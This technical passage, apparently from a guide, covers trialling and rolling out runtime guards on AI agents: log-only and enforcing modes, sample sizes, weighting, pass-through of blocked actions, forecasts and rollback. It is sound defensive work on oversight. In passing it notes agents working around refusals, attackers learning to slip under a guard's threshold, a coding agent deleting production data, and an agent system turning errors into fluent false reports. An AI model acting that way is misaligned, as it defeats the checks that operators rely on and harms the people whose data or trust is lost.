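In most episodes the guard flags nothing, so enforcement can't have changed them unless episodes affect each other. Including these episodes in the comparison only adds noise. Companies that test website changes have the same problem, because many visitors never reach the changed page. They often use *triggered analysis*, which the textbook chapter *Triggering for Improved Sensitivity* describes as filtering out noise from users the experiment could not have affected.

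For a guard, the trigger is the first would-block verdict. Until then the guard has blocked nothing in either arm, so whether an episode ever receives a would-block verdict doesn't depend on its arm, and the flagged episodes in the two arms can be compared fairly. *Zero to Hero* (2021) formally defines triggering the same way, counting a user in the control group as triggered if the user *would* have met the new feature in the treatment group. According to Wayfair, finding these users is itself an engineering problem, and a mistake can make the result more misleading than a comparison of all users. For a guard, log-only mode automatically identifies the corresponding episodes in the control group.

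If some would-block verdicts are redundant, the first verdict that would change the decision is a better trigger. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) uses the equivalent definition for web tests, where an observation is a trigger when the treatment and control outputs differ.

Later verdicts can't serve as a trigger, because the arms have already diverged by then. This is obvious with a stopping guard, since no episode in the enforcing arm can have a second verdict. The mistake is easier to make with a retry guard. Suppose each arm has 1,000 flagged episodes, and the team looks only at the "serious" ones, with two or more would-block verdicts.

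| Flagged episodes | Log-only arm | Enforcing arm |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 400, of which 60 harmful (15%) | 800, of which 30 harmful (4%) |
| Two or more verdicts | 600, of which 240 harmful (40%) | 200, of which 120 harmful (60%) |
| All | 1,000, of which 300 harmful (30%) | 1,000, of which 150 harmful (15%) |

The guard halves the harm overall, but it seems to raise the rate of harm among the serious episodes from 40% to 60%. Most agents in the enforcing arm found a safe way to continue after the first refusal and never received a second verdict. The 200 that did receive one are the persistent agents, and the team would be comparing them with a much more ordinary group in the log-only arm.

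The same reasoning applies to other events after the first verdict. The team can't restrict the comparison to episodes that finished, ran for at least ten steps or received no complaint, because enforcement may have influenced each of these outcomes.

#### Checking that the arms match

If the trigger works and traffic is split evenly, the two arms should have about the same number of flagged episodes. With 300 flagged episodes, a split of 175 to 125 would occur by chance about once in 200 trials. Experimenters call this imbalance a *sample ratio mismatch*. Microsoft reports that about 6% of its A/B tests had one, and that mismatches once affected about 10% of triggered tests at LinkedIn. *Taxonomy Of Causes* includes wrong trigger conditions and missing records of what would have happened in the control group. A guard trial could have either fault if, for example, the system logged a timeout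 as a block in the enforcing arm but left it out of the log-only arm.

A mismatch can also indicate interference. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states that triggered analysis assumes neither a user's own arm nor anyone else's affects who triggers. It suggests testing this by treating the trigger itself as an outcome. If agents in the enforcing arm leave notes about blocked commands in a memory that both arms share, agents in both arms may stop proposing those commands. The counts in the two arms would still match, but the flag rate would be lower than before the trial, so the team should also compare it with the earlier log.

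When the unit is an account, the team also has to count every later episode from an account after its first flag, in both arms, so that the comparison includes restarts and workarounds in episodes the guard didn't flag. The method in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) similarly includes all of a user's activity from the first trigger onward, even on days without a trigger, because a change can affect users beyond the session in which they encountered it.

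### How many episodes the trial needs

Suppose a guard flags 2% of episodes. In the log-only arm, 30% of flagged episodes are harmful, and enforcement reduces this to 15%. In both arms, 0.5% of unflagged episodes are also harmful, which is harm the guard misses. Enforcement therefore lowers the harm rate over all episodes from 1.09% to 0.79%.

For two equal arms with harm rates p₀ and p₁, the usual approximation for the number of units in each arm is

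$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the guard has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real effect of this size.

| Comparison | Harm, log-only | Harm, enforcing | Episodes needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 1.09% | 0.79% | About 16,200 |
| Flagged episodes | 30% | 15% | About 5,900, of which 118 flagged |

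Comparing only flagged episodes reduces the trial to a little over a third of its original size, and reduces the number of episodes that reviewers have to judge from 32,400 to 236. The team can still find the effect on all traffic by multiplying the 15-point reduction by the 2% of episodes that the guard flagged, which gives 0.3 points.

The advantage grows with the amount of harm the guard misses. If 5% of unflagged episodes were harmful instead of 0.5%, a comparison of all episodes would need about 88,300 episodes per arm. The comparison of flagged episodes would still need 5,900, because it excludes harm in unflagged episodes.

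Either method requires many episodes when the harm rate among flagged episodes is low. If enforcement reduced that rate from 3% to 1.5%, the team would need about 1,530 flagged episodes per arm, or 76,500 total episodes per arm. Many agent deployments will not produce that many in a reasonable time.

A cautious team may want to enforce on less than half of its traffic. With enforcement on 10%, the trial in the example needs about 26,300 episodes instead of 11,800, and the guard enforces in only about 2,600 of them instead of 5,900. The smaller share exposes fewer users to false blocks but makes the trial more than twice as long.

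Randomizing by account also raises the numbers. If each affected account has k flagged episodes, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within an account, the required number grows by a factor of about

$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

With five flagged episodes per account and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is three, so the trial needs about 17,700 episodes per arm even when the team compares only flagged ones. If the team ignored the correlation and stopped at 5,900 per arm, it would calculate too narrow a confidence interval and could easily mistake chance for an effect.

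### Weighting when blocks and passes mix

Some systems already randomize by call, perhaps because an engineer added a setting that blocks half of all flagged calls. Such logs contain information about full enforcement, but extracting it requires *inverse-probability weighting*. The team keeps the episodes in which every decision happened to match the one the guard would have made, and weights each by one over the probability of that match. With a for the decision in force, g for the guard's own decision and h for the history up to that step, the estimate of the average outcome under full enforcement is

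$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iY_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\mathbf 1[a_{it}=g(I_{it})]}{P(a_{it}\mid h_{it})}.$$

An unflagged call contributes a factor of 1, because the system always allows it. A flagged call contributes a factor of 2 if the coin blocked it and 0 if the coin let it through. The probability in the denominator is called the "logging probability" in machine learning and the "propensity" in medical statistics, according to Rawat (2026) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Rawat also notes that the weights need further assumptions to support a causal conclusion. One is the exchangeability condition described earlier for replay, which a coin flip guarantees.

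The estimate is correct on average, but it is close to useless for long episodes with many flagged calls. An episode in which all k flagged calls were blocked has a weight of 2ᵏ, so the weight is 2 for one call and 1,024 for ten. If a team has 1,000 episodes with ten flagged calls each, it can expect about one in which all ten coin flips came up "block", and there is a 38% chance that it has none. If it has exactly one, the estimated harm rate for these episodes is 102% if that one ended in harm and 0% if it didn't.

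With a true harm rate of 15%, the number of episodes needed for a standard error of three percentage points grows quickly:

| Flagged calls per episode | Weight | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | About 310 |
| 5 | 32 | About 5,300 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 170,600 |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem. The variance from individual steps multiplies, so the variance of a whole episode's weight can grow exponentially with the episode's length.

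The known repairs have limited benefits. One is to weight each harm only by the decisions that came before it, so that harm just after the third flagged call gets a weight of 8 instead of 1,024. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance. Another repair is to cap the weights, which, as Taufiq explains, reduces variance but adds bias. With a cap of 100 in the example, the estimated harm rate with enforcement for the ten-flag episodes would average about 1.5% instead of 15%. If 30% of these episodes were harmful without enforcement, the guard would seem to prevent 28.5 percentage points of harm instead of 15, almost twice the real reduction.

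It is much better to design the trial so that the problem doesn't arise. If the team flips the coin once per episode, the weight is 2 no matter how many calls the guard flags. The team can also wait to flip the coin until the guard's first would-block verdict, and keep the result for the rest of the episode. The trial then includes only episodes with a flag, which are the ones the team wants to compare.

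### Letting a random share of blocked actions through

Once the guard enforces everywhere, the team stops learning what the blocked actions would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether defendants miss their hearings only if the judge releases them. The judge chooses whom to release, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender that had no repayment records for the loans its officers had rejected.

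The payment company Stripe dealt with this by allowing some payments it suspected were fraudulent. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A model scores a million payments, and the company blocks all but a random 5% of those that score above 50.

| Score | Payments | Allowed | Fraudulent among the allowed | Weight | Estimated fraud |
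|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Each allowed payment above the threshold gets a weight of 20 because it represents itself and 19 that the company blocked. With these weights, the estimated precision is 80% and the estimated recall is 89% (80,000 out of 90,000). Without them, recall would appear to be 29% (4,000 out of 14,000). Stripe used the same weights when it trained the next model, so that the training data resembled payments as they would be without blocking.

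The estimate is precise because 5,000 payments is a large sample. An agent guard that would otherwise block 1,000 actions a month would let through only 50 of them. If 15 of those 50 were harmful, the estimate would be 300 harmful actions among the 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 180 to 450.

#### Varying the pass-through rate

A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so allowing it costs money and teaches the company little. The doubtful cases are close to the threshold. Manapat therefore recommends a pass-through rate that falls as the score rises, within a budget such as $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month. Each allowed payment then gets a weight of one over its own pass-through rate. In an example with four allowed payments, the calculation looks like this:

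| Score | Pass-through rate | Weight | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

At a threshold of 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. Fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 83%. If the company raised the threshold to 62, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 83%. The company could not learn this from the ordinary logs of a guard enforcing at 50. It can use the pass-through data to test any number of thresholds and models, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions that ran in it.

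Very low pass-through rates bring back large weights. Stripe first tracked its precision and recall over a moving window of 90 days, and the figures jumped. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments that had passed at a rate of perhaps 1 in 10,000. Each counted for 10,000 payments and moved the whole estimate when it entered or left the window. A minimum rate of 1% would limit the weight to 100. If 1% is too dangerous for some actions, it's better to leave them out of the random pass-through and report that they were excluded.

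#### One draw for the whole attempt

A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of passing, the fraudster would have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through, and the attempts would not be independent observations. Manapat therefore recommends making one random draw for each payment session and using the result to allow or block every attempt in it.

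An agent guard needs the same rule, with the episode or account in place of the session. For a chosen episode, the guard returns to log-only mode until the episode ends. This is the same experiment as the one before rollout, but with enforcement on 95% of the traffic and a small, permanent log-only arm. That arm also gives the team new unguarded episodes on which to replay other stopping guards. For every decision, the log should record the score, the verdict, the pass-through probability and what the system did, because the team needs all four to reconstruct the weights.

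Agent guards may need less pass-through than payment guards. A reviewer can recognize a command that deletes a customer's backups by reading it, whereas a fraudulent charge looks like any other until the cardholder disputes it, often weeks later. If reviewers can judge blocked calls from their text and context, the team can measure the guard's precision without letting any calls through. The team still needs pass-through to learn what reviewers can't tell from reading, such as whether the call would have failed anyway or whether the agent would have completed its task.

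### Actions too dangerous to let through

If 300 of the 1,000 actions that a guard blocks each month are harmful, letting a random 5% of the blocked actions through releases about 15 harmful ones a month. If each is a fraudulent charge of $50, estimating the guard's precision this way costs $750 a month. If each could wipe a production database or send patients' records to a stranger, no estimate of precision is worth the risk. The same objection applies to the log-only arm of a trial before rollout, where the team also lets flagged actions run.

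Before randomizing, the team should use a fixed rule to exempt such actions, and block or review them in both arms. The guard's score is a poor basis for this rule because it usually measures how likely harm is, not how severe it would be. *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots, has a separate check for operations that may be irreversible. Ordinary code identifies these operations, currently opening the gripper and pouring. For a software agent, the equivalent list might include deletions without a backup, payments above a certain sum and messages to people outside the company.

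The trial can't measure how many exempt actions were harmful. If 100 of the 1,000 blocked actions are exempt, the weights give no information about those 100, so the number of harmful ones among them could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Three other methods can narrow that range.

#### Human review

A person can decide on every exempt action, which gives the team a judgment on each one but no record of what the refused actions would have led to. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a human makes every decision but sees an AI system's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. A team could apply this to a guard by showing reviewers its verdict in a random half of their cases. Comparing the two halves shows whether the verdict helps reviewers decide better, even though nobody observes the outcome of a refused action.

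The trial doesn't show exactly how well the guard would do alone. If reviewers refuse 100 of 1,000 actions and the guard would have allowed 30 of those, the outcomes of those 30 are unknown, so the harm rate under the guard alone can only be narrowed to a range three percentage points wide. D'Amour notes that combining both arms of the trial can give a narrower range than either arm alone. The method also assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on who made it. An agent might react differently to a person's explanation than to the guard's standard refusal, which would break that assumption.

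#### Sandboxed continuation

The team can run the blocked action in an isolated copy of the system and let the agent continue there. It can do this for every exempt action instead of a random few, because running them in the copy doesn't harm customers. The copy has to be truly isolated, and realistic enough that the agent doesn't behave differently in it. As with snapshots, the method suits deletions and database changes better than emails and payments.

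#### Delay

Some irreversible actions become reversible if the system delays them. It can hold an email in the outbox for an hour, or keep deleted files in a holding area for 30 days. The team can then include these actions in the random pass-through, as long as someone checks them before the delay ends.

But a delay can change what the agent does next. In the earlier disk-space example, if the system only moves the archive to a holding area on the same disk, the agent finds no extra space when it checks and may then delete something else. The holding area would have to be on another disk for the episode to continue as it would after a real deletion.

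## Deciding to enforce and checking the forecast

Switching a guard from log-only mode to enforcement trades prevented harm against lost work. Let H be the number of harms enforcement would prevent in a week, T the number of tasks it would stop, m the cost of a harm and c the cost of a lost task. Leaving aside smaller costs such as reviewers' time, enforcement is worthwhile when

$$mH > cT.$$

In the earlier replay of 10,000 episodes, which we can take as one week's traffic, a stopping guard prevented 18 harms and lost 70 tasks. Enforcing breaks even if one harm is 3.9 times as bad as one lost task. Both counts are uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 11 to 28 for the harms and 55 to 88 for the tasks. The break-even ratio rises to 8 if the guard prevents 11 harms and loses 88 tasks, and falls to 2 if it prevents 28 harms and loses 55 tasks. A team that would give up more than eight tasks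 to prevent one harm can therefore enforce without much worry about chance, and a team that would give up fewer than two should not enforce.

The intervals don't account for harm that occurs after a stop. If harm still occurred in 5% of the 108 episodes that the guard would stop before any harm, the guard would prevent about 13 harms instead of 18, and the break-even ratio would be 5.6. A longer log-only trial would narrow the two intervals but would not show how often harm follows a stop.

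Some teams set separate limits on harm and task success, as Zhao and colleagues did for their two retry guards. If each bound has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried 97.5% bounds, and the stricter guard's forecast still met both limits, with harm at most 16.7% and success at least 38.7%. Separate limits are easy to audit, but they don't allow trade-offs. A guard with a success bound of 36.9% would have failed the 37% limit even if it had prevented all harm.

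### The cost of waiting

Each week the guard stays in log-only mode, it lets through harm that enforcement would have prevented. If a harm costs $1,000 and a lost task $100, enforcing the guard in the example is worth $11,000 a week. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that its trial missed a common kind of legitimate work. If it did, enforcement would prevent only 11 harms a week and lose 160 tasks, a net loss of $5,000. The team could run the trial for two more weeks to find out whether it missed such work.

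Let q be the chance that the guard is a bad one, ℓ the weekly loss if it is, and r the number of weeks a bad guard would stay in force. Let g be the weekly gain from a good guard and w the length of the wait in weeks. Waiting can pay only if

$$q\,\ell\,r > (1-q)\,g\,w.$$

The left side is the most that waiting could save, because it assumes that the extra weeks settle the question completely. If a bad guard would stay in force for 12 weeks, until the next model release, the left side is 0.2 × $5,000 × 12, or $12,000. The right side is 0.8 × $11,000 × 2, or $17,600. Waiting therefore costs at least $5,600 more than it saves, and if the guard is good, waiting lets 36 harms through.

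If the team could recognize a bad guard and switch it off within four weeks, the most that waiting could save would fall to $4,000. Waiting would then be worth its cost only if the chance of a bad guard exceeded 52%, compared with 27% if the guard stayed in force for all 12 weeks. If nobody would review the guard for a year, the most that waiting could save would rise to $52,000, and two more weeks of evidence could easily be worth their cost.

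In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) study the same trade-off in marketing, where some customers get the worse version during a test and the rest may get it afterwards if the test picks the wrong one. They find that the most profitable test is substantially smaller than a conventional hypothesis test would require, especially when responses are noisy or few customers are left to benefit. Their calculation counts only profit, but much of the harm in a guard trial may fall on people outside the company. If the team leaves that harm out of m, it will wait too long.

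The calculation is also valid only if log-only mode can provide the missing evidence. Log-only mode can't show how agents respond to refusals, but enforcing on a small random share of traffic would start to provide that evidence on the first day.

Trials can also drag on because nobody is responsible for ending them. Microsoft sets a date for enforcing some of the sign-in rules it adds to customers' systems. According to a May 2026 copy of Microsoft's *managed policies*, if a customer leaves such a rule in report-only mode, Microsoft enables it at least 45 days after introducing it and notifies customers 28 days beforehand. Customers can switch the rule on earlier or turn it off. Microsoft shortened the minimum to 30 days in August 2026, according to the documentation change log entry *Managed policies may enable after 30 days, with high-risk remediation scope clarified* (2026). Setting a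 date prevents an endless trial, but a rule can still take effect without anyone having read the results.

### Enforcing a few rules at once

There is a good argument for skipping the trial for rare, irreversible actions. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data. Suppose an agent proposes about ten permanent deletions a week, one in 1,000 of them is a mistake, and a mistake costs $500,000. Two weeks of log-only mode would have an expected loss of $10,000. Blocking all 20 deletions instead would cost $2,000 at $100 each, even if all of them were legitimate.

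The trial would also produce very little evidence. By the rule of three, the team would need about 3,000 deletions without a mistake to show that the mistake rate is below one in 1,000. At ten deletions a week, that would take nearly six years.

The argument against is that nobody has measured the disruption. The figure of ten a week may come from the team's memory, and a forgotten nightly job may delete another 400 expired backups. Blocking those would cost $40,000 a week, and the disks would start to fill up. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how this can happen with spending limits on a company's gateway to language models. A new limit counts what users have already spent in the current period, so if an administrator switches on a $500 monthly cap on the 20th, everyone who has spent that much since the 1st loses access immediately. The operators therefore put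 new controls through shadow mode or a limited pilot first.

A dry run would expose many of these surprises without a trial. The team applies the rule to last month's records, counts the requests it would have caught, and reads them. In the example, the team would find the backup job within an afternoon. The team can then enforce the rule while its other rules stay in log-only mode.

The rule can also hold the action for a person to review instead of refusing it. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system in which every request gets one of three decisions: allow, deny or human review. Actions that no rule covers go to review, as do some high-impact actions even when their paperwork is complete. Holding an action keeps a false block from becoming final, but it works only if reviewers can keep up. They can manage ten deletions a week, but 400 could create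 a backlog that leads them to approve requests without reading them.

### Promotion criteria fixed in advance

The people who built the guard often also choose q and decide whether a trial went well. They may want to see the guard in use, or fear complaints and leave it in log-only mode indefinitely. One remedy is *pre-registration*, a practice from experimental science in which researchers write down, before they see the data, how they will judge it.

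Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, applied pre-registration to an observer that checks the output of a system of language-model agents for internal errors that the system has turned into fluent but false reports. In one earlier incident, the system had turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Five fixed rules check each text, and if one fires, a language model reviews the text and must quote its evidence word for word. In log-only mode, the observer's verdicts appear only in a separate section of a daily report. In what Wu calls enforcing mode, they also lower quality scores and alert a person. The observer never blocks anything, so the study is evidence about how to decide whether to move from log-only to enforcing mode, not about how blocking affects agents.

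Wu set three criteria before reading the log-only data:

- no systematic false positive remained unfixed;
- the observer had made at least one confirmed correct detection, or had produced no verdicts during the trial;
- a day without verdicts cost almost nothing in calls to a language model.

In the first production run, a rule against repeated filler text produced a systematic false positive. It fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, and it would have fired again every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day. The registered trial then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, and produced no verdicts. Wu checked the criteria on 24 July, found that all three were met, and switched the observer to enforcing mode the next day.

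The observer went 26 days without a verdict. If days are independent, the formula behind the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its daily firing rate at $1 - 0.05^{1/26}$, or about 10.9%, so the trial is compatible with a verdict about every nine days. If all those verdicts were false, that rate might be tolerable for an alert that one person reads, but not for a guard that halts a company's payments.

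The observer also produced no verdicts on the 12 enforcing days that Wu recorded. Wu therefore reports its precision as undefined, since the registered rules forbade presenting a quiet period as a success. By 5 October, another 56 daily records had been added, again with no verdicts. If all 94 days are comparable, the upper limit on the daily firing rate falls to about 3%, but they may not be, because Wu added a sixth rule in August.

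None of this shows that the observer can catch new failures. In offline tests, it caught all six examples of known failures and none of four new kinds. Of the 24 past incidents Wu labeled, 16 left no trace in any text the observer could read.

#### A switch that did nothing

While preparing to turn on enforcement, Wu found that the program that launched the observer never loaded the file containing its mode setting, so changing the setting to "on" would have left the observer in log-only mode indefinitely. Wu also found that automatic tests had been writing fake failures into the production records about three times a day for roughly two months.

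Wu repaired both faults, but enforcing mode still had no effect on its first day. The software added the observer's verdicts to the list of problems only after preparing the input for the quality scores. It labeled reports as if the verdicts affected scoring, but the scores were identical to those in log-only mode. A code review found the mistake that day. The results could not have exposed it, because an observer that never fires produces the same scores whether or not it is connected.

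A disconnected observer would also have met all three promotion criteria, since it raises no false positives, produces no verdicts and costs nothing. A team that borrows Wu's criteria should also require that a planted test case trigger a verdict and, after promotion, the intended consequence. Wu tested the rules offline in a similar way, disabling each one to confirm that the failure it was meant to catch went undetected.

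Wu's assessment was pre-registered but not independent. Wu built the observer with Anthropic's model Claude, and they also labeled the incidents and wrote the paper together. But the registered rules did prevent some convenient choices. One rule excluded the first enforcing day because the field recording the mode was not yet in place. Another counted any relevant failure that a person found first as a miss by the observer. That rule would be useful for guards too.

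### A staged rollout with a written forecast

A team can limit the damage from a wrong decision by enforcing in stages. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes this sequence for a guard that checks the messages going into and out of production agents. Each new version must first meet fixed thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on held-out examples. After a person reviews it, the version runs in log-only mode on a sample of live traffic, then enforces on a limited part of the traffic, and finally on all of it. The version stays unchanged throughout. To change a rule, the team makes a copy, which starts from the first stage.

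*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) gives teams the choice to expand, stay or revert at each stage of a software release. It uses a sequential statistical test, which stays valid when people check the results repeatedly. With an ordinary test set to a 5% false-alarm rate, a team that checks its results ten times at regular intervals has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

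Before the first stage, the team should write down what it expects to happen. For example, a team might plan to enforce a retry guard on a random 10,000 of a week's 100,000 episodes and keep it in log-only mode on the rest. In an earlier log of 50,000 episodes, 1,000 had at least one call that the guard would have refused. The team continued 100 of these 1,000 episodes from snapshots. The agent tried again in 60 and completed its task in 45.

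| Quantity in the enforcing share | Basis of the forecast | Forecast | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with at least one refusal | Log-only verdicts | 200 | 170–230 |
| Refused episodes in which the agent tries again | Continued episodes | 120 | 90–150 |
| Refused episodes that complete the task | Continued episodes | 90 | 60–120 |
| Complaints about refusals | Support staff's estimate | 20 | 5–40 |

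The first range is the narrowest relative to its forecast, at about 15% either way, because it comes from 1,000 logged cases and doesn't depend on how agents respond to a refusal. The complaints forecast is little more than a guess, because a log-only guard blocks nothing and so produces no complaints about blocks. It is still worth writing down before the rollout, because afterward almost any number of complaints can seem normal.

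The table counts completed tasks only among refused episodes. Suppose 70% of the flagged episodes finished their tasks in log-only mode. Enforcement would then reduce completed tasks by about 50 out of 10,000, a drop that ordinary week-to-week variation could easily hide.

The forecast also needs a date and protection against later edits. Before they read the live results, Zhao and colleagues recorded a *hash*, a short code computed from a file, for one of their forecasts. Any change to the file would have produced a different code.

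### What a gap between forecast and result suggests

Traffic kept in log-only mode helps explain a gap between the forecast and the results, because it has the same mix of tasks over the same period but no refusals.

| Enforcing share | Log-only share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More or fewer episodes with a refusal than forecast | The same change in would-block verdicts | Drift in the tasks, the agent or its tools |
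| Episodes with a refusal as forecast, total refusals too high | No change | Agents retry more than expected |
| Refusals as forecast at first, then a steady change | No change, or a similar change later | Users, attackers or agents are adapting |
| Would-block verdicts as forecast, but few or no refusals | No change | The guard is not acting |

*Drift* is a change in the traffic since the trial that enforcement did not cause. If 260 enforced episodes have a refusal instead of the forecast 200, and the guard also flags 2.6% of episodes in the log-only share instead of 2%, enforcement is probably not the cause. The team should look for a new customer, a changed prompt or a model update, and then recalculate the forecast.

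If the log-only share still flags 2%, something about enforcement caused the 60 extra episodes. Users may be restarting refused tasks, or the guard may be refusing requests it failed to evaluate. In the *Persona Guardrail* system, 2.1% of production prompts are too long for the classifier, so the system rejects them without classifying them. If a team's guard blocked such prompts under enforcement, it could double the number of blocked episodes in the example, and a forecast that counted only the classifier's verdicts would miss all of these prompts.

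#### Retries

When agents retry after a refusal, refused calls outnumber the episodes that contain them. If 200 episodes contain 900 refusals, the agents are retrying much more than the episodes allowed to continue during logging suggested. The likely reasons are a vague refusal message that leaves the agent guessing, or a false block on a step the task requires. The team will usually learn more from reading 20 of these episodes than from another week of counts. If a later attempt succeeds, someone also has to judge whether the agent found a legitimate alternative or a way around the guard.

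If retries match the forecast but fewer tasks finish than expected, agents may be giving up sooner than they did in the test environment, or the live system may offer fewer alternatives. If tasks finish as expected but complaints are high, the team should check for delays and confusing messages. Few complaints are weak evidence of success, because people who can't finish a task often leave without complaining.

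#### Adaptation

Drift often begins on the date of some change to the system, whereas adaptation begins after enforcement and usually grows gradually. A fall in refusals can mean that attackers have given up or that they have learned what the guard allows. Many new requests just below the threshold suggest that they have learned. Without that sign, the team has to label a sample of the allowed calls to find out, because successful evasion produces no refusals. If attackers or shared memory connect the enforced and log-only shares, the log-only share will change too, and timing may be the only way to tell adaptation from drift.

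#### A guard that is not acting

When the forecast is 200 refused episodes, a week without any refusals is a clear sign that something is wrong. For a rule that should trigger about once a week, three weeks without a refusal would occur by chance about 5% of the time, even if the guard is working. A harmless test request that the guard must refuse, like the one sent before the trial, will show whether it is refusing requests.

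Several settings can cause this fault. One is AgentCore's engine-wide log-only mode, which overrides active policies. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a gateway that keeps its last working set of rules when it fails to load a new one. This is sensible for reliability, but an administrator can save a new guard that never takes effect. The gateway therefore reports the saved and enforced versions separately, and a team can compare them before looking for a subtler explanation.

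The guard may be repeating the mistakes it made in the trial, so a result that matches the forecast doesn't show that its decisions are good. The team still has to label a sample of the refusals.

### When log-only evidence expires

Log-only results describe one combination of agent, tools, rules and traffic. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a new model would act as the log showed when given the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 episodes. The original model, under the original settings, reproduced all 99 episodes, but the new model reproduced none. With 95% confidence, the new model would reproduce at most 3.7% of such episodes.

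So replay could not determine the outcome of any of the 99 episodes under the new model. That doesn't mean the new model would do more harm, or even that the guard would flag it more often. Even the original model reproduced only two episodes when Zhao and colleagues changed just the low-level code that ran it, and one when they changed just the numerical precision. Small differences in wording or order add up over an episode, but the average harm rate can stay much the same. In their other tests, outputs varied between runs, but the replayed harm rate still came within the margin they had set.

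A team therefore needs a short check when it changes the serving software and a new log when it changes the model. Suppose the guard flagged 2% of episodes with the old model. In 1,000 episodes with the new model, the team would expect 20 flags if the rate had stayed the same and 40 if it had doubled. An alarm set at 30 flags would go off about 95% of the time if the rate had doubled and about 2% of the time if it had not changed. The check would not detect a change in how the new model responds to refusals, so a retry guard also needs new continued episodes or a new enforcing stage.

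Other changes affect only part of the evidence:

| Change | What the team can still use | What it has to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Labels on old requests, as a test set for the guard | Flag rate, precision on live traffic, response to refusals |
| New threshold | The log, if it contains scores around the new value | Response to refusals at the new threshold |
| New guard model | Old requests and their labels | All verdicts |
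| Another rule goes into force | Verdicts on single requests | Decision flips |
| New refusal message | Log-only verdicts up to the first refusal | Retries, completed tasks and complaints |

Some of this work can happen before the change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend running a saved set of cases through both the current and the proposed rules, and listing every case that would newly be allowed, reviewed or denied. That list is much easier to examine than two versions of a policy. But the saved cases came from the old agent, so the list may leave out actions that only the new agent would propose.

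Evidence from the trial can also become outdated without any announced change, for instance when customers start using the agent for something else. Permanently keeping a small random share of actions in log-only mode would reveal a change in the flag rate, provided those actions are safe enough to let through. Otherwise, the team can set an expiry date for the evidence, such as three months after the trial, and repeat the measurement then.

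### Returning to log-only mode

The team should choose the conditions for rollback before the first stage, for the same reason that it chooses the promotion criteria early. Once a guard is in force, people can explain away each bad week as an exception. For the rollout in the example, reasonable conditions would be:

- fewer than 60 refused episodes complete their task in a week;
- a refusal or stop causes a serious harm that would not otherwise have occurred;
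- the guard fails or times out on enough requests to block more work than its verdicts do;
- complaints exceed 40 and a sample shows that most of the refusals behind them were wrong;
- the number of refused episodes leaves its expected range, and nobody can explain the gap within two days.

A serious harm or a failing guard justifies an immediate rollback. When checking the counts, it is better to set the dates in advance or use a sequential test. Otherwise, a guard that works as expected may fail one of many checks by chance.

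The rollback has to be quick. Wu could return to log-only mode by changing one setting, which made it easier to justify promoting an observer to enforcement before it had proved useful. AgentCore can also return a single policy to log-only mode. In the *Persona Guardrail* system, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previously active version. A team should rehearse the rollback and name someone on duty who can do it without calling a meeting.

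Returning a guard to log-only mode can be unsafe because harmful actions it was blocking can run again. If a guard against permanent deletions is blocking legitimate work, holding those deletions for a person to review is safer than letting them all run. The rollback can also be limited to the rule or tool that caused the problem. A guard that is failing to act needs repair, since returning it to log-only mode wouldn't fix the failure.

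A new agent model makes the old forecast inapplicable, but is not by itself a reason to roll back. Full log-only mode would expose users to an unfamiliar agent without the guard's protection. It is usually better to keep enforcing, leave a small random share of traffic in log-only mode where that is safe, and write a new forecast from the results.
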